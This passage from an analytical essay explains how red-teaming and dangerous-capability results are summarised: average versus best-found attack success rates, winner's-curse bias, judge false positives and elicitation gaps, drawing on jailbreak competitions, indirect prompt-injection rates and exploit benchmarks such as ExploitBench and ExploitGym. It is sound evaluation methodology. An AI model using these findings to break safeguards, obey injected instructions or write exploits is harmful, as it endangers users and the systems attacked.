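The 100% figure is the better guide to the risk from a determined attacker. A hospital deciding whether to give an agent access to patient records needs to know that skilled people with a month and a financial incentive always found an attack that worked. But the figure can't rank the models. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the same problem with image classifiers, where one defence may fail after 10 steps of an attack and another after 100, yet both end with a worst-case accuracy of zero. The top five contestants also tied, each with exactly 924 unique breaks. There were 968 combinations of model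 and behaviour, so the tie probably means that each of them had broken every combination that counted.

The share of attempts that succeeded distinguishes the models, ranging from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. An average like this is also the natural measure of exposure in ordinary use, provided the attempts resemble that use.

Contestants could reuse an attack once it worked, and they chose which models and behaviours to target. OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have inflated its success rate, according to the write-up.

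An average can also hide one severe failure. If a model provides a working nerve-agent recipe for one of 1,000 goals and refuses the other 999, the attack success rate is 0.1%.

The write-up gives another average, 12.7%, which The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reported as how often attacks succeeded. It combines 5.7% for direct attacks, which come from the user, with 27.1% for indirect attacks, which use hidden instructions. The 12.7% can't be the share of all attempts that succeeded, because that share is 3.5%, and it would have to lie between 5.7% and 27.1% if those were also shares of attempts.

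The 12.7% must therefore use different weights or a different denominator. Averaging the success rates of the individual behaviours, for example, could produce such a gap. Suppose contestants succeed in 50 of 100 attempts on an easy behaviour and 9 of 900 on a hard one. Then 5.9% of all attempts succeed, but the average of the two rates is 25.5%.

The competition also produced both universal and goal-specific results on the same models. Most successful attacks were specific to one behaviour and one model, but some worked widely with only the request changed. One of these succeeded on 58% of behaviours for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33% for Llama 3.3 70B. These are minimums for the universal success rate, because a better universal attack may exist. The goal-specific success rate for the same models was 100%. That gap is much larger than the one the image-classification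 guidelines describe, so the success rate of the best single jailbreak is a poor estimate of the worst case.

Gray Swan held a follow-up competition with 13 newer models, 464 red teamers and more than 272,000 attacks, according to its *Latest News*. NIST reports that contestants found at least one successful attack against every model. This is a much weaker claim than the 2025 result, in which every model failed on every behaviour, because it would hold even if each model had failed only once, on a single behaviour. It corresponds to the last row of the table for the running example, where a figure of nearly 100% was compatible with one goal that no method could achieve.

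### Between the average and the maximum

When the maximum is about the same for every system, testers can still compare systems by limiting the attacker's effort. Gray Swan built a benchmark of 4,700 stored attacks from the competition and ran it on 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten queries, most failed on close to 100%. The single-query results can still be used to rank the models, but the ten-query results show that the ranking would matter little to a persistent attacker.

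Work on image classifiers has moved in a similar direction. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticises researchers for measuring attacks with incompatible success criteria and unequal computing budgets. It favours curves that plot accuracy against how much the attacker may change the image. With a curve, researchers don't have to pick one point in advance, though anyone who needs a single number must still pick a point or measure the area under the curve.

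Another compromise is to choose the summary score according to its use, as Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) propose in *State of What Art?*, a study of how prompt wording affects capability scores. They tested 20 language models on 39 tasks, with many paraphrases of each task's instructions. On a rhyming task, the open models Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first place when scored on their best paraphrase, at 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 over all paraphrases. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum for a company that will build one fixed prompt into its product, and the average for a developer describing a new model.

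They also offer a combined score for platforms that serve many tasks:

combined score = maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)]

For Falcon this gives 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. The formula rewards consistency, which is reasonable when rating a product but wrong when measuring a danger. If the numbers were attack success rates, a model against which every attack succeeded 40% of the time would score 0.40 and look worse than one with a best attack of 74% and an average of 17%. An attacker who can find the best attack would prefer the second model, even though its score is lower.

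Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, report quantiles instead. They average each prompt template's score over all the questions, then rank the templates from worst to best. The median describes typical performance. They interpret the 95% quantile, the score that 95% of templates do not exceed, as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get.

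A high quantile is steadier than a maximum because it doesn't depend on a single template, but that is also its main weakness as a safety measure. With 100 jailbreak templates, five could work perfectly without affecting the 95% quantile, and an attacker needs only one. The quantile is also universal in Chouldechova and colleagues' sense, because each template is scored over all questions before templates are compared, so it can't show when every goal can be achieved with at least one template.

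Scoring 100 templates on every question is expensive. The method of Maia Polo and colleagues, called PromptEval, runs a small part of the table and estimates the rest. On the knowledge test MMLU it estimated the quantiles accurately for the cost of scoring two templates, about 2% of the full table. It gives each template a strength θ and each question a difficulty β, and models the chance of a correct answer as

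1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

This formula can mislead red teamers because it gives a template with a higher θ a higher chance on every question, which implies that one template is best throughout. In the running example, Method A is the best on Goal 1 and useless on Goal 2. The formula can't represent that pattern, so its fitted chances would give the same result for the best single method as for the best method per goal.

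### Weighting goals and categories

Every average over goals has weights, even if nobody chose them. Method A's 5% average weights the four goals equally. If half of real requests were for Goal 1 and the rest were divided evenly among the other goals, weighting by share of requests would raise the average to 10%. If the testers instead kept equal weights but added ten paraphrases of Goal 4, which no method achieves, the average would fall to 1.4%.

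Combining direct and indirect attacks can also change how categories rank. In the 2025 competition, direct attacks succeeded more often at giving agents a conflicting objective (7.0%) than at getting them to take a prohibited action (4.2%). Across all attacks, prohibited actions had the higher success rate, at 15.9% compared with 7.0% for conflicting objectives. The write-up reports no indirect attacks on conflicting objectives, while indirect attacks on prohibited actions succeeded 36.8% of the time. A ranking by overall rate would therefore mostly reflect how many indirect attacks each category contained.

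An average can hide a weak category, so a tester may report the worst category instead. In the competition, the worst category was confidentiality breaches, at 17.1%. One lucky attack won't push this figure to 100%, as it would with a maximum over single attempts. But the figure depends on how the tester defines the categories. If direct and indirect attacks are counted separately, the worst figure rises to 36.8%, for indirect attacks aimed at prohibited actions. Small categories are also more likely to come out worst by chance.

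Weights can reflect the size of the harm as well as its frequency. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic benchmark of 12 flawed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The score is the total value a model can steal in simulation, with eight trials per contract. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model, largely because it was the only model to exploit every contract.

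Weighting thefts in dollars is sensible because robbing a nearly empty contract does little damage, but a few contracts that hold a lot of money can then determine the ranking. Most red teaming has no such common unit. For example, there is no agreed way to weigh phishing emails against advice on pathogens.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) involved nearly all of these choices. The benchmark consists of 41 known bugs in Chrome's V8 engine. A model receives the faulty code and the patch that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build an attack. Automatic checks award up to 16 flags for progress, from running the faulty lines to full code execution, where the target runs whatever code the attacker chooses.

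Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on each bug and credited it with anything it achieved in any run, because they wanted to know whether a model could do something at all within a fixed number of turns. By this measure, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs (44%). Its success rate per run was lower. The median on those 18 bugs was two successes in three runs, which implies that between 28 and 44 of all 123 runs succeeded (23% to 36%).

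Lee and Brumley also ran a coached version, in which the software prompts a model to continue if it stops early and to wrap up when its turns are running out. They left these runs out of the headline score because models differ in whether they follow such prompts, and the score was meant to measure capability. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside V8's sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8, down from 16.

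Whether coaching helped Mythos Preview depends on which summary measure is used. With coaching, its mean score rose from 9.55 flags to 9.90, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, but the number of bugs it fully exploited fell from 18 to 16. Cheng and colleagues combine the coached and uncoached results and count 21 bugs exploited in at least one of them. An attacker can try both approaches, so 21 is the better estimate of what the model can do, while the uncoached 18 is better for comparing it with other models.

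The mean number of flags also has a weighting problem, because reaching the faulty function counts as much as full code execution. A model can earn nine of the 16 flags without escaping V8's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a bug from exposing the rest of the browser process. A model that earned only those nine on every bug would average 9.0, only slightly less than Mythos Preview, which produced 18 full exploits.

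Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports three measures for Claude Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off and five runs per bug in each of two versions of the test. The first is the mean number of flags captured, which was 11.80 in the plain version and 12.61 in the version where the software prompted the model to continue after it stopped early. The second takes three runs at random for each bug, finds the share of available flags that the model captured across them, and averages that share over the bugs. This share can't be lower than the average share for the same runs taken singly, because a flag missed in one run can be captured in another. The third counts full exploits across both versions, and Mythos 5.1 produced 222 in 410 runs, or 54%.

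The newer model succeeded in 54% of runs. With ten runs per bug, its 222 successes require at least 23 of the 41 bugs and could be spread over all of them, so it exploited between 56% and 100% of the bugs at least once. Mythos Preview's 44% is a share of bugs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 54%. Mythos Preview succeeded in at most 36% of runs without coaching, so the newer model has improved by considerably more than the ten-point difference between 54% and 44%.

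## Why a best-found result can be too high

The running example listed every method's true chance of success and assumed a judge that never makes mistakes. Real testers can try each method only a limited number of times, and their judge sometimes makes mistakes. Both problems tend to make the highest score they report higher than the true value. Even a correct score can overstate what the model does on its own, because someone else may have to pick the one good output from many bad ones.

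### Choosing among noisy scores

Suppose a tester writes 50 jailbreak prompts, each with a true success rate of 10%, and tries each one 20 times. A typical prompt will succeed twice, but by luck some will succeed four, five or six times. The best of the 50 will have an observed success rate of about 27% on average, nearly three times its true rate.

The 27% follows from the binomial distribution. A single prompt has a 95.7% chance of succeeding four times or fewer, so the chance that all 50 prompts do is 0.957^50, or 11%. In the other 89% of cases, at least one prompt succeeds five times or more. Repeating the calculation for every possible count gives an average maximum of 5.46 successes in 20, or 27%.

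Trying more prompts increases the overstatement. With 500 equally good prompts, the best observed rate averages about 35%. Trying each prompt more often reduces the overstatement. With 200 attempts at each of the original 50 prompts, the best observed rate averages about 15%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. The remedy is to run the chosen prompt again and report only the new attempts. The new attempts didn't affect which prompt was chosen, so they succeed 10% of the time on average, whichever prompt won. Another 20 attempts would give a rough estimate, with a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, and 200 would reduce the error to about 2. The tester also has to accept the new result, because retesting the runners-up until one scores well would be another selection with the same bias.

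In practice some prompts really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If s is the standard deviation of the true rates and e is the standard deviation of the noise, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average prompt is roughly

s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose the prompts' true success rates average around 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Trying each prompt 20 times adds noise with a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, so real differences between prompts account for 36% of the variance in measured rates. The best-scoring of 50 prompts would then have a measured rate of around 29% and a true rate of around 17%. That prompt is better than average, but its measured rate is about 12 points too high.

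The vulnerability is real in all these cases. The tester with 50 equal prompts gets about 100 genuine successes in 1,000 attempts, so the model can certainly be broken. The error is in the success rate reported for the winning prompt. This error is most persistent when testers take the best method for each goal, because they then choose among noisy rates on every goal, and averaging over goals doesn't cancel the bias.

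Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect on ordinary capability tasks. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a selection set. They then checked the results on 600 questions not used for selection. When the selection set had 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

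They also tested GEPA, a widely used program that improves prompts automatically. With 16 questions for selection, its scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task, but the real gain was 19.2. On a task about bank customers' queries, the scores implied a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's developers reported results on separate test questions, so their published gains aren't inflated in this way. The problem would affect a tester who used GEPA's internal score to measure what the model can do.

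Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions from the search on 64 new questions. This took about a tenth of the resources used for the search and removed the average bias. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a small confirmation run can't establish a gain of two or three points.

When new questions are scarce, testers can split the ones they have, choose the best prompt on one part and score it on the other, then repeat with different splits. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this on maths and law questions with 11 open-weight models. The best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was 1 to 3 points above the paper's reference value on average. Most of that gap comes from how the reference is calculated rather than from the winner's curse. The reference gives nearly equal weight to every shortlisted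 prompt, so it is close to an average prompt's score, which the best prompt should beat. A fairer comparison is between the score when the same questions are used for choosing and scoring, and the score when one half is used for each. These differed by 0.7 to 0.9 points, far less than with Hu and Tang's 16 questions.

### Scores on the goals used for tuning

Rerunning a test doesn't correct a score that is too high because of which requests the tester happened to choose. Suppose a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and each of 50 jailbreak templates works on a random tenth of all harmful requests. If the tester scores every template on the same 20 requests, the best one will again score about 27%, by the same arithmetic as before. Rerunning it on those requests will give exactly the same score. The tester has to try new requests to find that the template's true rate is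 10%.

Chouldechova and colleagues call a score in-sample if the tester computes it on the requests used to develop or choose the attack, and use "transfer" for a score on requests that the attack's developer hadn't seen. (A transfer attack, carried over from another model, is something else.) For a fixed set of templates, the two are related by

E[ max over t of (1/n) Σ s(t, Pᵢ) ] ≥ max over t of Pr[ s(t, P) = 1 ]

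where s(t, P) is 1 if template t succeeds on request P. The left side is the in-sample score that testers can expect from n requests, and the right side is the best template's true success rate on new ones. The left side can't be smaller, because the highest of several noisy averages is at least as high, on average, as the noisy average of the truly best template. The gap grows if the developer also adjusts the templates to suit the list. The "Top-1" rate in the paper on GPTFuzzer is an in-sample score of this kind.

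An in-sample score is still appropriate for an attacker with a single goal, who can keep adjusting the attack until it works and does not need it to work on anything else. But a claim that a jailbreak is universal covers requests nobody has tried yet, so it requires a score on new requests.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it passes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Real successes make up a share a of all attempts, and the judge passes TPR × a of them. Failures make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge passes FPR × (1 − a). The attack success rate that testers should expect is therefore

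expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Both systems have a true ASR of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs, but the expected measured ASR is 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other. For this to happen, the judge must count 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes on the first system (0.45 + 0.15), and 76% and 16% on the second (0.38 + 0.08). Testing more goals would not remove the false difference and would make it look more certain.

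Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems. But to use it, testers need separate error rates for each model and each method, so people have to label a sample of outputs from each. Few jailbreak studies report these rates.

Judges can make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive safe behavior as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave jailbreak success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so which of the two models appeared safer depended on the judge.

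Some of the error can cancel when the headline figure is a difference. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* and found that unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured rise equals the true rise multiplied by TPR − FPR, so it is too small. But attacks change the style of a model's replies, which can change the error rates. Three of the larger models appeared safer under attack, and Maple and colleagues list the judge's behaviour as one possible explanation.

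In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of how much the judge affects a published type of score. They studied Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models, three times each, and collected about 23,000 outputs. They then had the same outputs marked by Garak's own judge, which mostly follows fixed rules such as looking for refusal phrases, and by the language model Grok-4.1.

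Garak's judges and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of outputs in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of outputs in six. In the Misleading category, they disagreed on 97%. GPT-5.2 then independently marked the outputs in those 22 categories. Grok-4.1 agreed with GPT-5.2 89% of the time and Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time, although Garak's judges were more accurate in four categories.

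These accuracies measure agreement with another model, so they are only as reliable as that model's labels. GPT-5.2 matched a human's labels on 93% of 200 outputs, and in 10 of its 14 mistakes it counted a failed attack as a success. Erez and colleagues also conclude that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. This is an upper limit rather than an observed difference. It equals the share of outputs on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and their success rates would differ by that much only if every disagreement went the same way. The finding that Garak's default judges are unreliable in particular categories is better supported. Replacing them in the few worst categories raised overall accuracy from 72% to about 82% and added only $0.15 to the cost of a scan.

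### False successes over many attempts

A judge's error on a single attempt can raise or lower the score, but repeated attempts give more weight to the errors that raise it. A later attempt may make up for a real success that the judge missed, but once the judge wrongly passes a failure, the tester counts the goal as achieved and no later attempt reverses that.

Suppose a goal is impossible and the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A tester with a list of impossible goals would report success on nearly two thirds of them. In the running example, no method ever works on Goal 4, but this judge would mark it as achieved in 95% of searches that made 100 attempts with each of the three methods.

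A false-positive rate of 1% is a demanding standard for an automatic judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on two sets of outputs. The best judge, JADES, wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attempts as successes on one set and 3.9% on the other. On the harder set, which contained no outright refusals, only 64.7% of the outputs that JailbreakBench's judge counted as successes were real successes.

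Putting these rates straight into the formula would be a mistake, because most failed attempts in a real search are plain refusals, which are easier to judge than the outputs in the harder set. Errors also tend to repeat on the same goals. If a judge always misreads replies to 1% of the goals and never misreads the rest, 100 attempts per goal will produce false successes on 1% of the goals, not the 63% expected if errors were independent.

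In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, with no jailbreak. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% according to a judge that looks for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model that followed written scoring instructions. One of the researchers read the outputs and, using informal criteria, estimated the share at about 42%. With one attempt per request, the share was 0% according to all three judges. Repeated attempts therefore revealed a real weakness, but the first two judges made it look roughly twice as large as it was.

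A success that took many attempts deserves more suspicion than one that took few. If a judge catches every real success and wrongly passes 1% of failures, 8% of its passes are false when real successes occur on 10% of attempts. The false share rises to half when they occur on 1% of attempts, and to 91% when they occur on 0.1%. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026), a study of AI training on mathematical problems, reports that when human experts rechecked solutions an automatic checker had passed, the share of false passes was higher for problems that had needed more attempts.

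False successes can reverse a ranking of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had already marked as harmful. One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, relies on repetition, making up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after a correction for false successes. The same study found that four other judges did little better than chance on these outputs. They may do better on ordinary outputs, because this sample included only outputs that one judge had already marked as harmful and was therefore full of difficult cases.

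The study recommends collecting several passed outputs for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of passed outputs are real successes and the errors are independent, one passed output gives a 30% chance that the goal has really been achieved, and five give 83%. Having an expert read the passed outputs is better, and often practical, since a search with 100,000 attempts at 100 goals needs only one confirmed success per goal. The final judge should also be different from any that guided the attack. An attack that keeps whatever a judge scores highly will keep outputs that the judge scored highly by mistake, just as a prompt search keeps prompts that scored well by luck.

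### Finding the good output

With a perfect judge, ASR@k correctly counts the goals achieved, but an attacker who can't tell which of the k outputs is good may gain very little from them.

Suppose a program prints random four-digit codes. Each code has one chance in 10,000 of opening a particular combination lock, so the program's pass@50,000 is over 99%. But the program contains no information about the lock, and the person finds out which code works only by trying them. Having 50,000 codes therefore helps someone who can keep trying them on the lock, but not someone who gets only one try.

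The same reasoning applies to a model that gives a good answer on 1% of attempts. Its ASR@1,000 is practically 100%. Suppose an attacker checks the outputs one by one and acts on the first that seems right. The chance that this output is good depends on the attacker's test:

| How the attacker chooses | Chance that the chosen output is good |
|---|---|
| At random | 1% |
| Test that passes 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones | 8% |
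| Test that passes 90% of good outputs and 0.1% of bad ones | 90% |

More attempts would not improve any of these chances. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same limit in programming tasks where a model writes solutions until one passes a set of tests. Because the tests sometimes pass faulty code, more computation cannot raise accuracy past a certain point. When they counted the harm done by faulty code that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

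Every row of the table uses the same model, so the difference between 1% and 90% comes entirely from the attacker's ability to check the model's outputs. If a tester with a perfect judge reports 100%, readers who assume a novice would get the same help are mistaking the tester's expertise for the model's capability.

How much this matters depends on the task. Attackers can check exploits by running them, much as ExploitBench does, so its best-of-three results assume few abilities that a real attacker would lack. Ordinary programs can be harder to check. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, places software between proofs, which a program can check completely, and free text, which is much harder to check automatically. Any reader can judge a threatening letter, but toxin recipes are at the other extreme because a novice can't see the mistakes in them.

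When a model rarely gives the right answer, choosing its most common answer will usually miss it, so a majority vote can't replace the expertise needed to recognize it. *Large Language Monkeys* sampled 10,000 solutions to each of a set of mathematical problems and found many problems that the model solved only occasionally.

The main objection is that attackers can get help choosing among outputs. They may be able to test one step of a plan with little effort, compare an output with published material, or ask another model which candidate looks best. The scoring model used in Generation Exploitation chose outputs almost as well as the judge would have, which is some evidence for the objection, but it is limited. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the scoring model's developers had trained it in the same way as the judge, on similar data. The two therefore probably share many of their mistakes.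 Both also assess whether a reply complies with a harmful request, which is much easier than assessing whether its instructions would work.

The objection will get stronger as models get better at checking technical work, and in some fields it may already be right. Testers can find out by giving all k outputs to a novice, or to a model that attackers could obtain, and having experts score only the output that the novice or model picks. If the success rate is close to ASR@k, an attacker needs little expertise to choose. If it is much lower, ASR@k describes what an expert could extract from the model, and a severity rating should take that into account. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale does this by lowering the score when outputs need expert sorting.

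## Why a best-found result can be too low

Suppose the testers in the running example had never heard of Method C. Methods A and B achieve only Goals 1 and 2, so the testers' success rate would climb to 50% and stay there however many attempts they made. The true ceiling is 75%, because Method C can also achieve Goal 3. The gap comes from never trying Method C, not from judging errors or bad luck.

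Let T be the set-ups that testers tried, and A the larger set that somebody could use. Then

max over s in T of score(s) ≤ max over s in A of score(s)

where score(s) is the true score with set-up s. The best-found result estimates the left side, which is a lower bound on what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the two sides. Lucky draws and lenient judges can push the measured score above the true left side, but there is no reason to expect those errors to cancel the gap.

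A lower bound is enough to show that a model is dangerous, since one working exploit proves that the model can write one. But a developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound, which requires a reason to believe that untried set-ups would do no better.

### What moves the bound

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats elicitation as part science and part craft. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line or internet access, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. It also lists agent scaffolds, which are programs that run a model in a loop, giving it the results of each action and prompting it for the next. Testers can also allow more time or more tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), or train the model further. AISI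 says elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as increasing training computation five- to twenty-fold.

Ordinary faults lower scores too, so AISI's checklist includes looking for egregious failures, checking that the model is using its tools properly, and reporting techniques that didn't help. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared agent scaffolds in 2026, its scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. The researcher caught this only by reading the transcripts of tasks with suspiciously low scores.

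### METR's enhancement study

In March 2024, METR tried to measure how much further work on a finished model could improve its performance. It built a series of agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and ran them on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as setting up a web server or solving a beginner's hacking challenge. It had not used any of these tasks to develop the agents.

Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, it succeeded on about 5% of the tasks. With the same simple scaffold, the June 2023 release succeeded on about 30%. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points, roughly what its best agent gained from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These additions raised the score by another 8 points, to 38%, but that gain was not statistically significant.

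METR concluded that testers should not judge a model before it has had basic training in following instructions and acting as an agent. It tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to find after that training, though it still expected substantial headroom. METR was cautious partly because it had chosen some tasks because a similar agent could already do them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. But it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's restricted service, and somebody with the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) might do much better. Two publicly available agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model, so a careless choice of scaffold can easily hide a model's ability.

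The study was meant to inform the safety margin that METR's example testing protocol adds for improvements made after the test, whether by the developer or by someone who steals the weights. METR did not turn its results into a figure for the margin, but the figure chosen can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a developer regards 60% on these tasks as dangerous. If future improvements are expected to resemble METR's own modest efforts, the margin is 8 points, which raises the best agent's 38% to 46%, a pass. If they are expected to resemble OpenAI's, the margin is 26 points and the total is 64%, a fail.

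METR now reports a time horizon for each model, usually the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, to check whether METR's scaffolds hold models back. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each product did better. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

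That is decent evidence that METR wasn't missing an easy gain from these two products, but weaker evidence that no scaffold would do better. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help to a user who didn't exist, and METR thinks prompts telling the agents not to give up early could moderately improve both products.

The tasks can also limit the estimate, because testers can't observe an ability that no task requires, however well they elicit the model. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR needs much longer tasks to measure newer models.

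### More tokens

METR also checked whether its token limit was too low. Opus 4.5 was still improving in Claude Code as it approached its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million and found that the time horizon barely changed.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes hacking tests, run with the security company Irregular, in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Older models had mostly stopped improving at low budgets, so testers could once use small budgets without missing much.

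A small token budget mostly cuts off the longest tasks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the leading models' horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14 and made the past year's trend in horizons about 60% steeper. A regulator who relied on the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' ability and how quickly it was growing.

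More tokens don't help on every test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger token budgets than usual on five tests outside hacking. The budgets grew by very different amounts, so the last column below divides each average gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Test | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
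|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

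TerminalBench looks almost flat in the third column only because its budget increased by little more than a third. All six models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. HealthBench really was flat, at least with these techniques. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

These scores also depend on how the testers treated repeated answers. Models could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. An attacker who can't check each answer doesn't get that feedback, so the same score can be too low for one attacker and too high for another.

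### ExploitGym at two hours and six

Testers often limit time instead of tokens. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 tasks built from real software flaws. Each task gave the model an input that triggered the flaw, which the model had to develop into an attack that ran unauthorised code. With one attempt, a two-hour limit and standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15.

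Wang and colleagues then ran the two Claude models with a six-hour limit. Opus 4.6 levelled off at around 15 successes within half an hour. Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours and never clearly levelled off, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the two-hour limit undercounts its ability. One could not have told from the two-hour scores alone that the limit was long enough for Opus 4.6 but too short for Mythos Preview.

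Together, the seven models solved 190 different tasks in the two-hour runs. Including the six-hour runs raises the total to 239, which gives an idea of how much the two-hour limit lowered the result. Opus 4.6 can account for only about 15 of the 49 additional tasks, so most must come from Mythos Preview. Some of the 49 may be due to a lucky second run rather than the extra time. The number of exploitable flaws is at least 239, but it may be well below 898, because nobody knows whether every flaw in the set is exploitable.

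The definition of success also lowered the scores. Mythos Preview ran unauthorised code on 226 tasks, but 69 of them didn't count because it used a different flaw from the one provided. GPT-5.5 ran unauthorised code on 210 tasks, and 90 didn't count for the same reason. Excluding these is sensible when testing whether a particular flaw is dangerous, but an attacker who wants to get into a system can use any flaw that works.

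A model that stops early can look weaker than it is. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on seven tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and often stopped after classifying a flaw as unexploitable. Some of those classifications may have been correct. But its score is poor evidence that the newer model is less capable, and testers could check whether it is by prompting it to continue, as in ExploitBench's coached runs.

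Anthropic now reports ExploitGym results with time limits of both two and six hours, which lets readers see whether a model was still making progress at two hours. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, outperformed Mythos 5 on a revised set of 869 tasks. Each model also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw. When Wang and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6's judgments with those of human experts, it agreed on 56 of 58 exploits and wrongly accepted the other two.

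### When to stop

Testers commonly stop when more effort no longer raises the score. This plateau is evidence only about the techniques that produced it. The testers who knew only Methods A and B would see the score level off at 50% and learn nothing from that about Method C.

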